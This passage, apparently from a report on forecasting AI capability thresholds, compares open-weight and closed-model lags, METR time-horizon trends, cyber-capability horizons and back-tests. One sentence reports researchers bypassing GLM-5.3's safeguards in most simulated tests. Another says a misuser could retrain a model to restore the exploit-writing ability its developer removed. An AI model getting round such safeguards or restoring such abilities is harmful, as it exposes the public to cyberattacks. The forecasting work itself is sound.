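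Estimates of the lag can also differ because they use different end dates. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Measured from Fable 5.1's date, the lag is 52 days to the first public access, 64 to the release of the weights, and 93 to Raschka's article. The 52-day figure is right for someone willing to use Moonshot's service, and the 64-day figure for someone who wants a private copy. The 93-day figure is the age, in early December, of the capability level that the best open-weight model had reached.

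Raschka also notes that laboratories may reach a score earlier with private models, so an estimate based on public releases understates how far open models trail what a developer's own staff can use. But most people who would misuse a model can't use an unreleased one, and an open-weight model may be the first they can use for a given job. The public could not use Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. For writing exploits, GLM-5.3 may have been the first model roughly as strong as Mythos Preview that anyone could run without another company's filters. If so, a forecast of what the public can use should use GLM-5.3's release date, however far it lagged behind Mythos Preview.

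### Why open models catch up quickly

Published methods are one likely cause. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, and other developers can also learn from the weights. A developer can then make large gains without training a new base model. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to more reinforcement learning and new synthetic training environments. It used the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and announced the new model two months later. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot also improved K3 mainly through further training. These cases do not show how much either company learned from other people's publications.

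The evidence for talent is indirect. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company has released GLM models since March 2021, so it already had experience building models when R1 appeared. Four companies produced the six models in the table of lags. A broad supply of capable researchers would explain this better than one exceptional team, but shared methods would also help explain it.

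Having less computing power is a better explanation for why Chinese developers trail US developers than for how quickly they catch up. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet catching up can take much less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 1% of the operations xAI used for Grok 4. K2.5 came out more than six months later and has a slightly higher ECI. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if that figure were off by a factor of ten, the difference would still be large.

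#### The dispute over distillation

The most contested explanation is distillation, or training on another model's outputs. US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, and alleged that it had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was strong on general benchmarks but weak on cyber ones, since Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter would also have made its outputs a poor source of hacking skill. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse on the long attack than on narrow tasks, so K3's weakness on the long attack is not strong evidence that Moonshot copied Claude.

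Moonshot denies the charge. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, 佘 (2026) relays the company's statement that K3 improved mainly because of original architecture, including a new optimiser and new forms of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text). 佘 acknowledges that Chinese developers released no major flagship for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and that critics took this as confirmation of the charge. 佘 then cites K3.1 Pro, which improved on K3 despite the defences, as the clearest counterexample.

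K3.1 Pro is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers can advance only by distillation. By Raschka's measure, it was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 days for K3. But Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences improved, or found a way around them. An original architecture also does not rule out training on another model's answers. Neither the accusation nor the denial shows how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

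How a forecaster should treat unreleased models depends on how much followers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, they cannot begin copying a model until they can get its outputs, so a developer that keeps its best model private would lengthen the lag. Withholding a model would delay them less if they mostly use published methods and their own research.

### What a forecaster should change

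A single average lag hides too much variation to be useful for dating a threshold. A better starting point is the set of waits between a closed model's record and the first open-weight model to match it. Using only the six open-weight models in the table of lags gives:

| Closed record | Released | First of the six to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (API version) | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B | 220 days |
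| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 122 days |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 days |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 195 days |

If a closed model crosses a threshold on 1 January and each of these waits is equally likely, an open-weight model has a one-in-six chance of crossing it by the end of June and a two-in-three chance by the end of August. The longest wait would end in mid-October. Adding other open-weight models to the comparison could shorten the waits but not lengthen them.

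The uncertainty is wider than this, because all six waits ended with just three open-weight releases. A forecaster should allow some chance of a wait outside the observed range and use waits from the relevant subject when there are enough of them. For a threshold that requires a long autonomous attack, AISI's results on simulated networks are a better guide than the ECI.

The forecast should also include every developer that could plausibly produce the next leading model. Someone who followed only Meta would have missed R1, and someone who then followed only DeepSeek would have missed the advances from Moonshot and Z.ai in early 2026. If three developers each have an independent 60% chance of releasing an open-weight model above the threshold within eight months, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If a government rule or a shared technical obstacle would stop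 all three, that probability could be as low as 60%.

A capable developer may also delay releasing its weights or never release them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security work. eWeek quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. Once the weights were public, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The delay pushed back the public's crossing date by about two weeks, but the safeguards probably did little to delay it further.

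Alibaba has kept some models closed. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Financial pressure may lead other companies to do the same. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence called Z.ai's finances "completely unsustainable", and charging for access to its best model would be one way to raise revenue. To account for this, a forecaster can estimate when a developer will have the capability, the probability that it will release the weights, and a distribution for the delay if it does.

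Developers can also release weights after removing part of a capability. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before release. A misuser with a private copy could try to restore that ability through further training. The released model's score on exploit writing is therefore a lower bound on what a skilled group could get from it. A novice's crossing date may depend on whether someone else shares a retrained version.

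## Extrapolating the series to a crossing date

A running maximum stops at the latest release. To estimate when it will cross a threshold, a forecaster puts the scores on a scale where past progress is roughly straight, fits a trend, finds where the trend meets the threshold, and estimates how far off that date could be. Forecasts disagree mainly because forecasters fit different models, start the trend in different years, and treat sudden jumps differently.

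### Choosing a scale

A time horizon that doubles at a steady pace makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR found that such a line fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and very small differences in the data would have produced very different ceilings. The record ECI score has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so it can be extrapolated without a logarithm.

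Whether a trend looks straight depends partly on the scale, though. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals, so one more point may not always mean the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted mainly to models in that range will overstate the pace of improvement and predict later crossings too early.

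A rescaled chart of each model's estimated ability, instead of its horizon, almost matched METR's original. A straight line may therefore describe ability well even where the corresponding hours are inaccurate. But METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether longer ones contain another flat stretch or a steep one.

### From a trend to a date

If the leading model has a horizon of H on date d₀, the threshold is a horizon of T, and horizons double every D days, then

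crossing date = d₀ + D × log₂(T / H)

Suppose the best model an actor can use has a horizon of 20 hours on 1 January 2027, and the threshold is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon has to double three times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, contains three doubling times that a forecaster could use:

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Crossing date |
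|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 11 August 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 29 January 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 25 September 2027 |

This crossing is three doublings away, so each extra day of doubling time delays it by three days. The choice of trend matters more for thresholds that are more doublings away.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the crossing between mid-November 2027 and late April 2028. The starting point is also uncertain. If the true horizon were 10 or 40 hours instead of 20, the crossing would come one doubling time (131 days) later or earlier, respectively. Treating 10 to 40 hours as a 95% interval and the two errors as independent gives a range from late August 2027 to early July 2028, assuming the trend continues.

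### How firm METR's trend is

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months. The January 2026 update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. With the new tasks, METR lowered its estimates for the same two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for the same GPT-5 model by 55%. In the example above, this revision would make the crossing date 102 days earlier. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

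The choice of statistical model matters most for the newest AI models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. In a March 2026 research note, METR reworked the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways. The last column below shows two of the changes as delay, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Delay to a later crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours | None |
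| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 54 days |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | 97 days |

Giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon because a few failures on very easy tasks make the standard curve shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those problems.

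Errors in the human times also make the crossing date less certain. METR's note suggests that correcting for them could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how the same kind of uncertainty affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that would move the crossing date by about five months.

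A forecaster can avoid some of this by defining the threshold as a multiple of a named model's horizon, such as eight times that of Opus 4.6, instead of a number of hours. An error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor then cancels out. Errors would not cancel if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, and this could also bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether this happened.

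METR has since extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A trend from automatically scored software tasks will probably give too early a date for a threshold that depends on judgement.

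### Time horizons for cyberattacks

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking in 2026, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder, the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of a little over three hours. *Import AI 452*, a newsletter issue on the study, notes that both models were above both trend lines, so even the faster trend may underestimate progress.

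The token limit affects the crossing date about as much as the trend does. A larger token budget raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the faster rate. An actor who can pay for the larger budget could therefore cross a threshold ten months before one who cannot. Part of the gain may come from a second try, because the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study.

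AISI tracks a stricter measure, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI describes how its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model moved the later estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For a threshold three doublings away, the published rates give very different waits:

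| Estimate | Doubling time | Wait for three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 29 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 months |

A forecaster can compare these rates but should not join horizons from different studies into one series. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a forerunner of the Lyptus study. That earlier study found a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025. Going from six minutes to three hours by February 2026 would take about five doublings in eight months. On Lyptus's own trend, horizons would grow less than threefold in that time, so most of the difference must come from new tasks and test conditions.

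### Which models the line should follow

The simplest method fits a line through the record-setting models only. Applied to the ECI record in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, it gives these dates for a threshold of 170 points:

| Records in the fit | Points per year | Line reaches 170 |
|---|---|---|
| All 17, from GPT-4 | 12.7 | 22 March 2027 |
| 13, from o1-mini | 12.9 | 28 February 2027 |
| 8, from GPT-5 | 14.2 | 26 January 2027 |

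This method assumes that record scores are accurate and that future records will follow the same line. It tends to predict the crossing too early. Lucky scores are more likely to set records, which raises the line. The line also passes close to each record on its release day, whereas the running maximum stays flat until the next release. If the line reaches the threshold between releases, the actual crossing doesn't happen until the next model comes out. With a typical gap of 52 days between releases, the average delay is about 26 days.

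Another approach fits a line through all models and adds an allowance for the leader:

leader's score at date d = a + b × d + k × s

Here a + b × d is the average model's score, s is the standard deviation of scores around that line, and k is how many standard deviations above the line the leader usually scores. This method uses much more data, so one model's score being high by chance has less effect on the result. It assumes that leaders and followers improve at the same rate. The estimated date will be too late if the leaders are improving faster, or if developers start releasing many small, cheap models that lower the average. It will be too early if the followers are improving faster.

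Quantile regression fits a trend line to a high percentile directly. For the 95th percentile, the fit penalises each point by which the line falls below a model's score 19 times as heavily as each point by which it exceeds one, so about 5% of models end up above the line. This allows for the leaders improving at a different rate from the rest. But with 40 models, only about two lie above the line, and they largely determine its slope. The estimated crossing date will usually be too late when many models come out, because the best of 50 is well above the 95th percentile. Adding weak models to the sample also lowers the line.

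A trend with a break allows the rate of progress to change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of ability. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a single straight line fit best. Reinforcement learning has concentrated on work that a computer can check, so a forecaster should not assume the same break in every subject.

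The estimated crossing date will be too late if the forecast ignores a lasting speed-up in the trend, and too early if it extrapolates a temporary one. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update, predicted that the recent doubling time of about 3.5 months would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. A threshold three doublings away would be reached in 10.5 months if the 3.5-month doubling time lasts, 21 months if it returns to seven immediately, and 15 months if it returns to seven after six months.

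Recent evidence points towards acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the estimate depends on which developers' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI was 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and 1.4 times with every developer's models included. A gap that took a year to close at the old rate would take 6.3 months at the first figure and 8.6 months at the second. The lower figure is better suited to a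 forecast for the whole pool.

### Why more developers raise the maximum

The best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few. Suppose N developers release equally good models on average, each model's score varies independently around that average, and F(x) is the chance that one model scores no higher than x. Then

chance that the best score exceeds x = 1 − F(x)^N

This rises with N for any score that one model might or might not beat, so the expected maximum rises too, even if no developer improves any faster. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2 ECI points:

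| Developers | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |

Going from three developers to ten adds 1.4 points, which brings a crossing forward by a little over a month at the recent pace of about 1.1 points a month. Going from ten to twenty brings it forward by less than three weeks. The effect is smaller when developers share methods and chips, because their scores then rise and fall together. New developers well behind the leaders add very little.

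The gain from new developers happens once, but it can look like faster progress while it is happening. If the field grew from three developers to ten over a year in which the average model improved by 13 points, the record would rise by 14.4. Extending that slope would add a spurious 1.4 points every year, even after companies stopped entering. To avoid this, a forecaster can fit the trend to a fixed group of developers and add the effect of new entrants separately.

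More frequent releases also distort the trend by shortening the flat stretches in a running maximum, which raises its average even when the underlying rate has not changed. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a sloping line between successive records instead of holding each score flat, and still found an acceleration.

### Allowing for jumps

A smooth fit treats each new model as the trend plus a little noise, which was a poor description in spring 2026. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded even its faster February trend. AISI could not measure by how much, because both models solved almost all of its longest tasks. On Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

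If the trend as of March had put the crossing of a threshold in November, a model 7 months ahead of the trend would have crossed it in April. The forecast would have been badly wrong even though the line fitted every earlier model well.

Once a jump has happened, the forecaster has to decide what it implies for later models. Suppose that in April 2026 the old trend was still 12 months short of a higher threshold:

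| After the jump | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| Later models return to the old line | April 2027 |
| Later models keep the 7-month lead | September 2026 |
| They keep the lead and improve 1.5 times as fast | Mid-July 2026 |

AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Because the evidence is so limited, a forecaster can keep all three dates and assign each row a probability.

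A forecast can also include a possible future jump. Suppose the trend will reach the threshold in ten months, and there is a 30% chance that a developer will first release a model 7 months ahead of trend. The release could come at any time in that period with equal probability, and later models would keep the lead. If the jump comes in the first three months, the crossing happens at the end of the third month. If it comes later, the crossing happens immediately. The possible jump moves the average date only from 10 months to 8.6, but it creates a one-in-ten chance of a crossing within about 3.3 months. Someone preparing for the threshold needs to know about that chance, which the average does not show.

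The 30% is hard to estimate. The clearest examples of such jumps are the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and Mythos Preview in 2026, and two cases are too few to establish a rate. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview, so jumps by different developers may not be independent. Each actor's series must also include the jump on the date when that actor could first use the model.

### Testing the method on the past

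To back-test a method, a forecaster freezes the data at a past date, makes a forecast from what was known then, and compares it with what happened. The ECI record gives a simple test. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.35 on 23 April 2026. A straight line through the records available at three earlier dates would have predicted that score as follows:

| Data frozen on | Records in the fit | Predicted date | Error |
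|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2035 | Almost 9 years late |
| 1 September 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 17 March 2026 | 37 days early |
| 1 January 2026 | o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro | 9 May 2026 | 16 days late |

The two later forecasts did well because the trend held, while the first failed because reasoning models were about to arrive. Its line did not reach o1-mini's score until January 2027, but OpenAI released o1-mini 11 days after the freeze. A narrow interval based on how well the line fitted those four records would have missed the outcome.

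This test is also easier than real forecasting, because it uses scores from the May 2026 version of the index. A strict test needs a copy of the index saved on each freeze date.

Epoch AI has published a broader test of this kind. It fitted each of its eight curves to early data, scored the predictions for later models, then added one observation and repeated both steps. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could not show how fast progress was speeding up. Epoch AI scored errors in predicted ability, not in crossing dates. It also designed the split after reasoning models had appeared, so the split's success does not show that anyone could have predicted the break in the trend.

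Forecasts published in advance avoid that problem. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

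However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The rise from 5 hours to 12 in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about two months, but the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR got without public tasks implies nearly five. The forecast could therefore look badly wrong or only a little slow, depending on which tasks METR counted. A back-test needs a fixed rule for measuring the outcome as well as for making the forecast.

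Forecasts that give a probability of a crossing by a stated date should also be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the crossing happens by that date and 0 if not, so lower is better. If the crossing happens, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. It takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck, and freeze dates a month apart provide little independent evidence because the same few releases decide most of the results.

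### Adding delays for other actors

A trend through closed models dates the crossing for people who can use those models. For someone who needs a private copy, the forecaster adds the wait for an open-weight model:

open-weight date = closed date + wait

Both terms are uncertain, so the forecaster should combine their distributions. Suppose a closed model has a 25% chance of crossing on 1 January 2027, a 50% chance on 1 April and a 25% chance on 1 July. Take the six waits measured earlier from the ECI record, which ran from 122 to 286 days, as equally likely. If the closed model crosses in January, every wait ends within the year. Five of the six do if it crosses in April, but only one if it crosses in July. The chance of an open-weight crossing by the end of 2027 is

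0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 5/6 + 0.25 × 1/6 ≈ 0.71

Adding the average wait to the average closed date gives a single date in early November, which leaves out the 29% chance that the crossing comes in 2028 or later. The calculation also assumes that the wait does not depend on how the closed model crossed. A large jump could take longer to match, in which case the waits should be drawn from similar jumps, if there are any.

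A limited budget adds a separate delay of about one to two years for an actor who can afford a tenth of the initial cost. An actor willing to use any model crosses as soon as a closed or open-weight model is good enough and cheap enough. The simulation should therefore draw a date for each route and keep the earliest, rather than automatically adding the budget delay to the open-weight wait.

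## How the crossing date differs from forecasts for one developer

Adding developers to a series can make its crossing date earlier but never later. How much earlier depends heavily on the threshold. In Epoch AI's May 2026 ECI table, Anthropic passed 150 points six months after the first developer did, but was among the first to pass 155.

### Crossing dates at 145, 150 and 155 points

The dates below are new calculations from every scored row of Epoch AI's table, using each model's release date. The numbers in brackets are days behind the ecosystem frontier.

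| Series | 145 points | 150 points | 155 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem frontier | 25 Mar 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 5 Feb 2026 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 (22) | 7 Aug 2025 (0) | 5 Feb 2026 (0) |
| Google | 25 Mar 2025 (0) | 18 Nov 2025 (103) | 19 Feb 2026 (14) |
| Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 (188) | 5 Feb 2026 (182) | 5 Feb 2026 (0) |
| xAI | 9 Jul 2025 (106) | 17 Feb 2026 (194) | Not by late May 2026 |
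| Meta | 8 Apr 2026 (379) | 8 Apr 2026 (244) | 8 Apr 2026 (62) |
| Open-weight models | 25 Jul 2025 (122) | 20 Apr 2026 (256) | Not by late May 2026 |

The open-weight Qwen3-235B passed 145 points two months before Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first Anthropic model to do so. A forecaster who followed Anthropic and added a lag for open-weight models would have predicted the opposite order. The models passed 150 points in the usual order, with the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passing 74 days after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 155 points on the same day.

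Three thresholds are a small sample. Across all eleven whole-number thresholds from 145 to 155, OpenAI was 8 days behind the frontier on average and never more than 23. Google averaged 65 days behind and Anthropic 116. A developer's lag can change greatly between thresholds one point apart. Google passed 146 points 50 days after the frontier but passed 147 points 216 days after it, because its June 2025 model scored 146.72 and its next improvement came in November.

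Tracking two developers can still give a late crossing date. Every record in this range came from OpenAI or Google, so tracking those two would have given the right date each time. Tracking Google and Anthropic would have given dates that were 58 days late on average.

### How firm the order is

Many of these dates depend on tiny differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 in November 2025. With another 0.11 points, Anthropic would have reached 150 73 days earlier than it did.

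The May intervals extend several points either way, but they overstate the uncertainty about how the models rank. Even GPT-5, which defines 150 on the scale, has an interval from 146.38 to 157.62, so some of the error probably shifts all the models' scores together. Epoch AI's September 2026 version fixes GPT-5 at 150 and gives narrower intervals for the others. Gemini 3 Pro's interval is 151.28 to 155.05, compared with 150.79 to 161.36 in May.

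We can use the September version to estimate how likely each May ordering is to be right. For the percentages below, we treat each September score as the centre of a normal distribution, take the spread from its 90% interval, and assume that errors in different models' scores are independent.

| Order in the May version | Order in the September version | Chance that the May order is right |
|---|---|---|
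| 145: Google before OpenAI | Reversed | 40% |
| 145: open weights before Anthropic | Reversed | 43% |
| 150: OpenAI before Google | Same | Over 99% |
| 150: Google before Anthropic | Same | Over 99% |
| 150: Anthropic before open weights | Same | 99% |
| 155: OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day | OpenAI 126 days earlier | 17% |

The order at 150 is therefore reliable, but the order at 145 could almost as easily have been reversed. In September, Qwen3-235B's score fell to 144.77, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on the same day as Sonnet 4.5, missed 145 by 0.01. As a result, the first open-weight model to pass 145 was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025.

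The tie at 155 broke because GPT-5.2 Pro's score rose to 155.07 and Opus 4.6's fell to 154.98. As a result, OpenAI's crossing date moved earlier, to December 2025, and Anthropic's moved later, to April 2026. Google's date moved from February to August, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changed by only two points.

Independence is a rough assumption because models take many of the same tests. Counting how often each order occurs in Epoch AI's resampled refits would avoid this assumption.

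The lag also depends on the standard for "catching up." Epoch AI estimates an average open-weight lag of four months, counting an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it wins in at least 5% of refits. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, as in the table of crossing dates, the average lag is six months.

The choice of tests could move the open-weight dates further. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. If the private tests are the better guide, open-weight models reached each level of real ability about four months later than public scores suggest.

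### The same comparison for cyberattacks

In February 2026, a forecaster of AI hacking ability could track either Anthropic or OpenAI with little difference in the result, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had similar time horizons in the Lyptus Research study. The choice made a large difference by April, when Mythos Preview was about four months further ahead of trend on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI than GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

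ExploitBench allows a rough comparison of when models passed a threshold of 50%. Anthropic's vetted partners gained access to a model above the threshold on 7 April, with Mythos Preview, while GPT-5.5 scored well below it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the open-weight GLM-5.3 among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4%, so Sol must have scored higher, and OpenAI passed the threshold no later than Sol's release on 9 July. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

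A forecaster who followed OpenAI could therefore have been up to three months late for those partners, even though OpenAI led the general index when Mythos Preview appeared. These dates are less certain than the ECI ones because the scores come from different testers. Forecasters could not have gotten much warning from the general index because it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build the current Cyber-ECI.

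The leading model can change with the hacking skill tested. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster who set a threshold just below that score and followed only American developers might have missed the crossing. But some of the test's tasks are faulty, so small differences between high scores are weak evidence about ability. Safeguards on the public versions of the American models may also have lowered their scores.

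### Forecasts made before the crossing

Past crossing dates show how much the choice of series matters when the scores are already known. Forecasting a future crossing date also requires extrapolation, and a single developer's series has fewer records to fit.

No published study appears to have compared forecasts from single-developer and pooled series. The dates below were newly calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. For each series, a straight line is fitted to the models that set a record within that series from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. An earlier start would mix two rates of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

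The threshold is 160 points, which the ecosystem frontier crossed on 23 April 2026 with GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Records in the fit | Forecast from data to 1 Sep 2025 | Forecast from data to 1 Jan 2026 | Date the series crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 17 Apr 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 |
| OpenAI | 11 Apr 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 |
| Google | 29 Jan 2026 | 17 Mar 2026 | Not by mid-Aug 2026 |
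| Anthropic | 28 Sep 2026 | 18 Sep 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 |
| Open-weight models | 3 May 2026 | 25 Sep 2026 | Not by mid-Aug 2026 |

The pooled forecast made at the first cut-off was 6 days early, and the one made at the second was 28 days late. Forecasts from OpenAI's series alone were about as accurate, because OpenAI set most of the records in the pooled series.

The January forecast for Anthropic was 148 days later than the actual ecosystem crossing. A perfect forecast of Anthropic's models would still have been 47 days late, because Fable 5 came out on 9 June. The other 101 days came from extrapolation error, since Anthropic improved faster in 2026 than its earlier records implied.

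The forecasts for Google erred in the other direction. Google's best score had jumped from 136.19 in January 2025 to 144.63 in March, which made the line steep. Excluding the three models from before that jump moves the January forecast from 17 March to 27 May. The original forecast was only 37 days from the ecosystem date, but this was luck, since Google's own models had still not reached 160 by mid-August. Every Gemini model added to the index since February had been a smaller Flash version.

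These results are evidence against fitting each developer separately and taking the earliest date. That method would have selected Google's forecast both times, which was 84 days too early from the first cut-off and 37 days too early from the second. The earliest of several noisy forecasts is often the one that errs most toward early dates, and fitting the pooled records largely avoids this problem.

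The open-weight forecast moved by almost five months between the two cut-offs. The first fit gave great weight to the jump to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and progress slowed in the following autumn. A lower threshold of 155 points provides a check. The January fit predicted that open-weight models would pass it on 24 May 2026, but the first to do so was Kimi K3, released on 16 July.

This test used only one threshold and two cut-offs, with scores that Epoch AI later revised, so it cannot establish how accurate any of these methods is in general. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on 23 April runs from 157.20 to 164.78. At 14 points a year, the interval extends about two and a half months of progress below the trend and four months above it. The six-day gap between the pooled and OpenAI forecasts is therefore meaningless. The four-month gap between the pooled and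 Anthropic forecasts is harder to dismiss, especially since the gap was even larger in the forecasts from the first cut-off.

### When following one developer is enough

A forecast for one developer is nearly right when that developer leads on the ability being forecast. OpenAI led on the general index for most of 2025, but Fable 5 took the record in June 2026. A forecaster who keeps following last year's leader will not notice the change until they score other companies' models.

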